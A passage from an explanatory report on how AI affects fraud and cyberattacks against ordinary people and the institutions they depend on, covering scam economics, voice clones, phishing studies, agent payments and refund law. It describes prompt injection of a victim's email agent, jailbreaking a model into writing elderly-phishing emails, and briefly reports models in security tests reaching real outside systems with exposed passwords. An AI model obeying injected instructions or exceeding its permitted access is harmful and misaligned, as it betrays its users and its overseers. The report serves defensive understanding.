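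Workers dropped anyone who had little money, seldom replied or kept having doubts. This is good evidence that the effort a scam took used to protect people like Ruth. If a gang needs a worker to chat with a target for six weeks, it would rather target someone wealthier.

| Stage | What limited the numbers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a person | Somebody had to research each target | Read profiles or stolen emails for signs of money and loneliness |
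| First contact | Language barriers, and filters that recognise repeated messages | Write fluently in many languages and word every message differently |
| Building trust | Weeks of chat, with a few dozen conversations per worker | Draft replies from the chat history, and swap faces in short video calls |
| Extracting payment | Skilled senior staff, and accounts to receive the money | Little so far, because gangs leave this stage to their best people |

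All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But nobody described a model running a whole scam, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

If models did all the chatting, which is the work of 87% of the staff, and all 300 people moved to the remaining jobs, the division could handle at most 1 ÷ 0.13, or about 7.7, times as many victims. To grow further without hiring, it would need a model that could also take the money.

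Cheap conversation may also change the stories scammers tell. Herley thought the ridiculous "Nigeria" emails spared scammers the work of answering people who would never pay. Here is an invented example, in which each victim pays $2,000:

| | Ridiculous story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 50 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 3 | 5 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | $5,000 | −$10,000 |
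| Profit if each reply costs $0.50 to handle | $5,975 | $9,500 |

When each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle, a believable story attracts too many people who will never pay. At $0.50 per reply, it earns more than an obviously silly one, so the scammer switches to it and robs five people instead of three. If this is right, scam emails are obviously silly partly because labour is expensive, and people who rely on spotting silliness will be more vulnerable as labour gets cheaper.

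### Phishing emails to older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, between one and three each. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. Meta's model wrote one of the emails, an offer of free coffee at a charity event, without objection, even though the request gave the goal as "scam users for money".

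The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. But nobody had to enter a card number or send money, so the clicks don't show how many people would have lost money. The trial also had no emails written by people, so it didn't test whether AI makes phishing more convincing. It does show that scammers no longer have to write the emails themselves or know the recipient's language.

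### A week of chatting with a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent sent short bursts of text, made small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. When it forgot something, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

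On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human, and one called spending time with it "almost addictive".

The comparison isn't entirely fair to human scammers. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, whereas a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and a manager threatening him. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity tool. Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment skipped the early period when many real targets stop replying. Installing a free app is also much less risky than handing over one's savings.

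However, an AI that is only as good as a human scammer could still be profitable for a gang, depending on its price, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Asking people for real money

The best evidence on persuading people to give money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 2,888 people to a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. Each person then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour.

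The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each. But the money was a small windfall, and the charity was real. People guard their savings much more carefully, and they have good reason to distrust a stranger with an investment tip. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they no longer detected any effect on donations. That matters less for fraud than for charity fundraising, since a thief may need only one payment.

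In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage seemed to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as a lonely stranger would have to write at a human length and pace, so it would lose much of this advantage. Even so, most scam workers couldn't match a coached elite debater. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

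### Cloned voices

A voice clone is an artificial copy of a particular person's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones of 220 voices on 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, they said yes about 80% of the time. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

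Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people on clones made from about four minutes of speech. According to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, against 62% of the real voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, and listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. That figure could easily be due to chance, because the study had only 22 listeners and two artificial voices. Neither voice was a clone.

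*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test, an online game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71% of the fake voices, only slightly fewer than in a similar test in 2021, but just 61% of those from commercial systems. The share of real voices that players recognised as real fell more, from 73% to 64%.

Suppose Ruth's neighbours receive 100 urgent calls for money in a relative's voice, 10 of them fake. At the rates Müller and Choong found, people who judge by ear would fall for three of the fakes and disbelieve about 32 of the 90 relatives who really needed help.

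All these listeners heard strangers' voices, and people may be better at detecting a clone of a voice they know. The little evidence on this isn't reassuring. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The voice and number together were highly persuasive, although 14 participants are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

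Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian. The caller said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro wired him $5,400, but her daughter was actually at work.

### Do scammers need the newest models?

Most of these scams don't need frontier models. The AI that did well in the week-long chat ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. In 2024, a commercial voice-cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. In Heiding and Lermen's trial, eight of the twelve successful emails came from Meta's models, which were not the most advanced at the time. Keeping Mythos 5.2 from the public therefore does little to protect Ruth from a romance scam.

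Safeguards on the public models don't help much either, because romance scams are mostly friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting chats through three companies' content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. By contrast, one of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency.

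New releases could still add risk by making good conversation cheaper. Once a model costs less than a trafficked worker, gangs lose their main reason to keep people at the keyboards and much of their reason to drop Ruth. A stronger model might eventually handle the payment stage, where insiders say the scammer has to improvise and read the victim's emotions. But scammers could already buy most of what they need from AI by 2025, so the risk now probably depends more on how quickly gangs adopt it than on the next model.

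### When the victim's AI agent reads the message

If Ruth lets an AI agent handle her email and bills, a scammer can try to manipulate it by prompt injection. He can hide instructions in a website or database, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An invoice could also contain an instruction, invisible to Ruth, to forward her bank statements. The attack is possible because the agent receives Ruth's requests and the invoice as text in the same conversation, and has to distinguish her instructions from the scammer's.

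Models differ greatly in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attackers in a large public competition had far fewer successes against some models than others. The judges also checked whether an agent's visible reply hid the attack from its user, who might otherwise notice that something was wrong.

An agent can also fall for an ordinary lie. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, first gave six email agents phishing messages from old public collections, and the agents caught every one. The researchers then had an AI repeatedly rewrite its instructions for composing phishing emails, keeping each change that fooled a particular agent more often. They did not allow hidden commands, so the emails had to work by persuasion. In one email, a supposed colleague chatted about a shared project and then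 asked for a secret access key.

Four of the six agents became much easier to fool, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still resisted fairly well. In a wider test of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests. The researchers scored only what the agents chose to do, and a real email service might have blocked some of these messages before any agent saw them.

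Agents that spend money have similar weaknesses. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small sums of real digital currency and had them buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price.

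| Model | Success on the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 96% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% |

Each model tried each task only once, and the researchers' company sells access to AI models, so it has an interest in agents that spend money. Even so, the gaps between models are too large to be luck. Although a scammer can manage with an old model, Ruth is much safer if her agent runs on one of the best. A free or cheap assistant may not use one.

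Copies of the same AI agent are likely to fall for the same scam, whereas people differ in what fools them. A scammer who finds wording that works on one person's agent can send it to everyone who uses that agent, and may succeed as often as with tailored messages for the effort of a mass mailing. The developer can also fix the weakness in every copy at once, which nobody can do for people.

Developers therefore also limit what an agent may do. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask for approval before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. A successful attack can override such training, so it is safer to put the limit outside the model. *APort Vault* (2026), which replayed 4,371 human-written attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank, describes a separate program that compares every transfer with a list of what the user has permitted. If Ruth has approved only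 her landlord and the electricity company, a deceived agent can try to pay a stranger, but the program will block the transfer. The agent could still forward her private emails to an attacker, because a limit on payments doesn't cover email.

### Defences that don't rely on spotting the lie

If people can't tell a daughter's voice from a clone of it, they need a check that doesn't depend on the voice. The simplest is to hang up and call her on a number they already have. A scammer can make an incoming call show a trusted number, but an outgoing call normally reaches the real phone. Del Mastro discovered the fraud as soon as she called her daughter, but she had already paid.

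A family code word works in a similar way, because a clone copies a person's voice but not what they know. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence, and a professor who studies voice and persuasion recommends a code word in Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The word has to be hard to guess, and it shouldn't be in emails a thief might read. Neither source measured whether families remember to ask for the word in a panic, and forgetting seems the most likely way for it to fail.

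A delay on unusual payments would help people who forget. Del Mastro became suspicious when her daughter didn't appear at the agreed meeting place, so she might have kept her $5,400 if the bank had held the transfer until the next day. But the delay would also have held up the money in a real emergency. Delays should work better against a fake kidnapping than against romance baiting, whose victims may trust the scammer for months.

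Phone companies can label calls, but a label may not give people the information they need. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes a test of a "Verified Number" sign beside the caller's number. The sign helped people decide to trust a call, but not work out what the caller wanted, so a scammer with a properly registered number could benefit from it.

Software could also detect cloned voices. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than people, but they warn that detectors do worse on unfamiliar voice systems. False alarms are also a problem. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine calls, someone who gets 1,000 calls a year would see about 50 false warnings and would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

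Banks have an advantage over both because they can see where the money is going. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

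## Harm that reaches people through the institutions they depend on

The bank protected the physician from his own mistake when it declined his payment. If thieves had broken into the bank, he could have done nothing about it. Ruth depends on her clinic in the same way. It keeps her medical history on its computers, and she can't install their updates or choose the receptionist's password.

Attackers gain far more from breaching an institution than from targeting a school secretary like Ruth. One intrusion can expose the records of millions of people or stop a service they need that day. The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had prepared for months, according to the company's investigation, and nobody would spend that long attacking one secretary. Automation strengthens the case that institutions are the main target because it lets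 an attacker keep trying.

### Many attempts on one hospital

Suppose each attempt to break into a hospital has the same small chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. That gives:

chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

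If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A model that makes 1,000 attempts will probably get in where a human intruder who gives up after 20 would probably fail, even if each of the model's attempts is no better than the human's.

But the attempts have to differ from one another, and an attacker soon runs out of new things to try on Ruth, who has a phone, an email account and a bank login. A hospital has thousands of staff accounts, old servers, networked scanners and suppliers who log in from outside, and it has to secure all of them. The attacker could instead spread his 1,000 attempts over 1,000 people like Ruth, with the same 63% chance of catching somebody. But that would get him one person's accounts, while a single success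 at the hospital may lead to every patient's records.

The formula exaggerates the danger if the attempts are too similar. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that worms and botnets already attack on a huge scale but repeat the same technique, so a target that withstands one attempt usually withstands them all. AI could make each attempt different, but a thousand copies of one model may try many of the same approaches, so their attempts are probably less independent than the formula assumes.

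Most organisations also have several defences, such as a password, a firewall and restricted permissions. Lohn's version of the formula covers this. If an attacker has to get past n defences and each fails with probability p, then:

chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − p^n)^k

If three defences each fail one time in ten, an attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, as in the table. Over 1,000 attempts, a fourth defence lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 9.5%, and a fifth lowers it to 1%. The attacker would then need 100,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. For this to work, the defences must also fail independently, but one stolen administrator password may get an attacker past several of them.

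An attacker who learns from his failures is much more dangerous. If each defence he beats stays beaten, he fails an average of n(1 − p)/p times before getting through, where n is the number of defences and p is his chance of beating one on each attempt. For the same three defences, that is only 27 failures. The defences only slow him down, so defenders have to detect him before he gets through. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take about 20 attempts apiece to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through undetected is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

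If hardly anyone at an organisation reads the alerts, the chance of detection might be 0.5% per attempt instead of 5%. By the same calculation, a single attacker would then have about a 24% chance of getting past all 15 defences unnoticed, and the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds would be about 94%.

### A break-in for $168

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models against a simulated network with strong defences but no people monitoring it, and reported the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network, Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and software that looks for attacks on individual computers. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier networks for the model to find, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

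The models started on a computer with network access but no password for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain control of the Windows computers in the research area. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical (median) run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

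The models studied how the network's software worked, tested their theories and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, attacking a small, weakly defended network.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer of OpenAI couldn't simply repeat the test. No person or AI responded to alarms. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network already and reach protected computers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

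The test may also have been harder than a real attack in other ways, because the network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old software that real organisations accumulate. AISI thought a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results.

The simulation's lack of defenders is probably its most important limitation. A large bank has people on duty at night who might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. A small clinic often has nobody, so it is closer to the simulation in this respect.

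The price also shows why criminals would choose institutions first. If a gang could buy such an attack for $168, and the average ransom is over $2 million, it would break even if one attempt in 12,000 led to a payment. If it spent the same amount breaking into the accounts of someone who might pay $500, it would need to succeed one time in three. Both figures leave out the work of negotiating and laundering the money, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Cheaper break-ins make Ruth a more attractive target than before, but her clinic is still a far more attractive one.

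### Organisations that attackers used to overlook

Many organisations have escaped serious attacks for the same reason as Ruth. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). They run old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

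Many of the institutions people depend on were protected because there were too few skilled criminals to attack them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection, as it may for individuals, and to make attackers harder to identify. Police often recognise a criminal group by its habits, such as the tools it reuses or the hours it works, and an AI agent may not have such habits.

Criminals may hold back to avoid provoking governments, so cheaper attacks might not lead to many more attacks. Murphy and Stone argue that this restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. The group that attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said it had never meant to cause widespread shortages.

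Murphy and Stone write about companies, but small hospitals, councils and schools have many of the same weaknesses. A break-in may cost a large bank its own money, so the bank has a strong reason to pay for a security team. If a council loses its residents' personal details, much of the harm falls on the residents. A council also has to choose between spending on security and on social care, and a hospital can't easily restart a scanner while patients are waiting. A school may depend on one technician who also repairs the projectors. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

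This also helps explain why experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In a 2019 model that Murphy and Stone describe, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who checks only a few places will probably miss the flaw that the attacker finds, but one who spends enough may find every flaw. So AI could make Apple safer while making Ruth's clinic less safe.

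Size alone doesn't make an organisation safe. Equifax, an American company that keeps credit histories on most adults, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. It installed the fix within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told Equifax to automate its updates and keep a complete list of its systems. A model that continuously searches the internet for old software will find a single server that people can easily forget.

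A cheaper defence can be enough if somebody responds quickly. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* on two simulated attacks in which testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility soon noticed the testers and shut them out, but the government organisation didn't act on its alerts. In Lohn's terms, the entrances failed in both cases, but detection differed.

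### What attackers have done so far

For most of 2026, observed attacks fell well short of the warnings. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found.

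Three weeks later, the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of these attackers may be existing criminals who have started using AI, so the total number of attacks may not have risen as much.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. The attackers combined hacking software originally written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They needed something that would keep trying familiar tricks on a great many organisations, not a model like Mythos 5.2. AI companies have also seen by accident that basic methods can work. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such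 as reusing exposed passwords.

This weakens the idea that restricting the strongest models will protect small institutions. It also means ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly and using two-factor authentication, would have stopped many of these attacks.

Defenders have AI too, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that their mistakes do more harm to them. Patients suffer if a hospital's own agent crashes a server while installing a fix, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes it can move on to the next hospital. Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* that the Google-owned security company Wiz has used AI to look for flaws in hospitals and railways and offers infrastructure operators free scans. Such scans can help a clinic find flaws, but it still needs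 somebody to fix them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and the site where Ruth books her appointments may well be one of them. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that had been in the code for more than a decade and could let an attacker take over a web server.

People had already found one of the PHP flaws during a security audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP security team knew of no way to take over a server with it, and possible fixes risked breaking other software, so the work repeatedly stalled. In 2026, researchers examined the code again with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The security firm Calif developed working exploits and reported the flaws on 11 August, and OpenAI, Wiz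 and the security company Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The flaws are so old that nobody can be certain of this. But if several teams found them within months, criminals with similar models would probably have found them soon.

The developers planned to keep the details secret until everyone could install the fix, but the plan nearly failed. Rumours spread on social media two days before the release. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the video kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a software distributor, of releasing repaired copies early and so giving attackers a chance to study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

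The foundation released the fix on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) wrote on 30 October that the internet had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

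The risk remains for sites that haven't installed the fix. Security researchers at Cisco, a networking company, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. The fix covers only PHP 8.2 and later. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them had versions too old to receive updates. As with old home routers, many of these sites' owners probably don't know they have a problem.

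The episode partly supports both views of AI. People could find the first flaw without AI, as the calm view holds, but they didn't recognise the danger until somebody had built an exploit. Defenders then had ten weeks to prepare, and used them well enough to prevent a disaster. Ruth had no part in this, and if her clinic's website was vulnerable, she had to rely on somebody there having heard the news.

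### Services that stop without an attack

A hurried emergency update can interrupt a service by breaking the system it was meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

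AI may have played an indirect part in at least one case. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. It is not known whether hurried repairs contributed to the other outages. Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators nevertheless treated the outages as a preview of worse to come. It advised executives to decide which systems matter most and to practise restoring them.

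That advice is useful whatever the cause. If the clinic can switch to paper records for a day, Ruth may still get her appointment.

### From the stolen file to the person

A break-in at an institution often gives thieves the means to attack individuals. If Ruth uses the same password for the clinic's website and her email, a thief who steals it from the clinic can try it on her email account. Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form, but a program can scramble millions of common words and compare the results with the stolen data, so it would soon find a password such as her dog's name. Her email is especially useful to a thief because other services send password resets there.

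Criminals used programs to try stolen passwords on other sites long before frontier AI. The task requires no understanding, so a better model adds little. Models are more useful for combining leaks, as the political hacker did for his search engine.

Identity theft is harder to undo. With Ruth's name, date of birth and social security number, a thief may be able to take out a loan in her name, which she discovers when the lender asks for repayment. She can change a stolen password but not her date of birth. Because stolen details like this stay valid, one more leak may add little to the risk. If thieves already have her details from Equifax, they gain nothing by stealing them again from her clinic.

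Her medical history is different, because the clinic may be the only place that has it. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, first demanded a ransom from the company. Then, without needing to break into any patient's phone, he emailed patients demanding about €200 each in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private.

The Vastaamo case matters to the dispute over people and institutions because one intrusion gave the blackmailer most of what he needed to threaten thousands of people separately, including their secrets, names and contact details. To illustrate what a model could add, suppose a thief has the records of 30,000 patients and sends all of them the same threat. If 1% pay $200, he collects $60,000. He could instead have a model read every file for five cents each, or $1,500 in total, and write each patient a threat about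 whatever that patient would most want to hide. If 2% then paid $200, he would collect $120,000.

So Ruth could become a victim of a targeted attack because the thief chose the clinic and its files included her information, even though nobody had targeted her personally.

### Passkeys, unique passwords and credit freezes

Ruth can't prevent the break-in, but she can make some of the stolen data useless. Each of these measures deals with a different use of it:

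| Measure | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A unique password for every site | A thief using the clinic's password on her email | Someone tricking her into typing the password on a fake page |
| A passkey | Both of the above, for sites that support it | A thief getting in through a weak account-recovery process |
| A credit freeze | Most new loans and credit cards in her name | Misuse of her existing accounts, or blackmail |

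A password manager is a program that generates and stores passwords, which makes it practical to use a different one for every site. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of matching digital keys. The private key stays on Ruth's devices or in her password manager. The website keeps only the public key, which can confirm that she has the private key but can't be used to log in, so stealing the website's database doesn't give a thief her login. The passkey also works only at the site's real address, so even a convincing fake page can't collect it.

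Passkeys are probably the most useful of the three against AI-assisted crime, because they don't depend on Ruth noticing that a message is fake. But if the site still lets people log in with a password, or reset the account by text message, a thief can try that instead.

A credit freeze stops a credit bureau from showing a person's credit history to new lenders, most of whom won't lend without it. Freezes are free in the United States, but people have to request one separately from each of the three main bureaus and lift it before they apply for a loan. One of the three is Equifax, so people whose data was stolen from Equifax have to rely on the same company for part of their protection.

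None of this protects Ruth's medical file. Once a thief has copied it, neither she nor the clinic can make it secret again. Paying him wouldn't help much, since he could keep a copy.

### Encryption that only institutions can replace

Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. It protects Ruth's connection to her bank and, if the clinic uses it properly, her stored medical file. If somebody found a way to break a widely used encryption method, strong passwords wouldn't help her.

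This became a public worry in late 2026, partly because of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. They report results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer and works on certain mathematical problems related to the new encryption standards. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

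Cryptographers didn't consider this an emergency. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards for lattice cryptography. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep switching to quantum-resistant encryption. On 3 December, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

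The other development concerns encryption that people use today. That same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster because of unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's. Without the details, outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is.

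Ruth can't fix this herself, because both ends of a connection have to support the new encryption. Her phone and browser will probably get it in routine updates, and a large bank can pay specialists to replace its old systems. Her clinic may have to wait years for a supplier to replace its systems. A thief who has already copied the clinic's encrypted files can keep them until somebody finds a way to read them.

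## Who ends up paying for an attack

An attack on an institution like the clinic can leave Ruth worse off, but an institution can also lose money when the attack is on Ruth. If a thief uses a flaw in her phone to empty her bank account, her bank usually has to cover most of the loss. Who loses the money depends heavily on the law, and above all on who made the payment.

### When the thief makes the payment

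In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody other than the customer started it without permission and the customer did not benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card or passcode within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, and one who takes longer loses at most $500. A customer who does not report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can also lose whatever the thief takes after those 60 days. For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the customer's loss to $50.

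Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. The rule covers only consumers, so the school where Ruth works has no such protection for its own account.

British and EU customers have similar rights. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If AI made phone exploits common, banks would therefore have to refund most of the money that thieves took from ordinary accounts.

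### When the customer makes the payment

If a scammer persuades Ruth to send the money herself, Regulation E doesn't oblige her bank to refund it, though some American banks refund certain impostor scams voluntarily. But if she instead reads out a security code over the phone and the scammer makes the transfer himself, the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, considers the transfer unauthorised, and the bank has to refund her.

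Britain has gone much further. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into sending money from one British account to another, which officials call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The sending firm normally has to pay the refund within five business days, and the receiving firm has to cover half of it. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. More than 99% of eligible claims still fall below the lower limit, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the regulator.

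A firm can refuse a refund if the customer was too careless, unless a vulnerability made the scam hard for the customer to resist. The rule also doesn't cover card payments, payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a victim's own accounts.

In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money they had lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). But only 301,500 of their 438,300 claims were eligible. Frontier Economics, which also counted many of the losses that the rule leaves out, found that refunds had risen from 54% to 65% of the money lost. The share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they keep records differently. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December.

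The EU has agreed on a narrower refund. Its new Payment Services Regulation will require banks to repay customers who are deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, if they promptly tell the bank and the police. It doesn't cover fraudsters who pose as a relative (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation isn't law yet. National governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December. The refund rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so not before autumn 2028.

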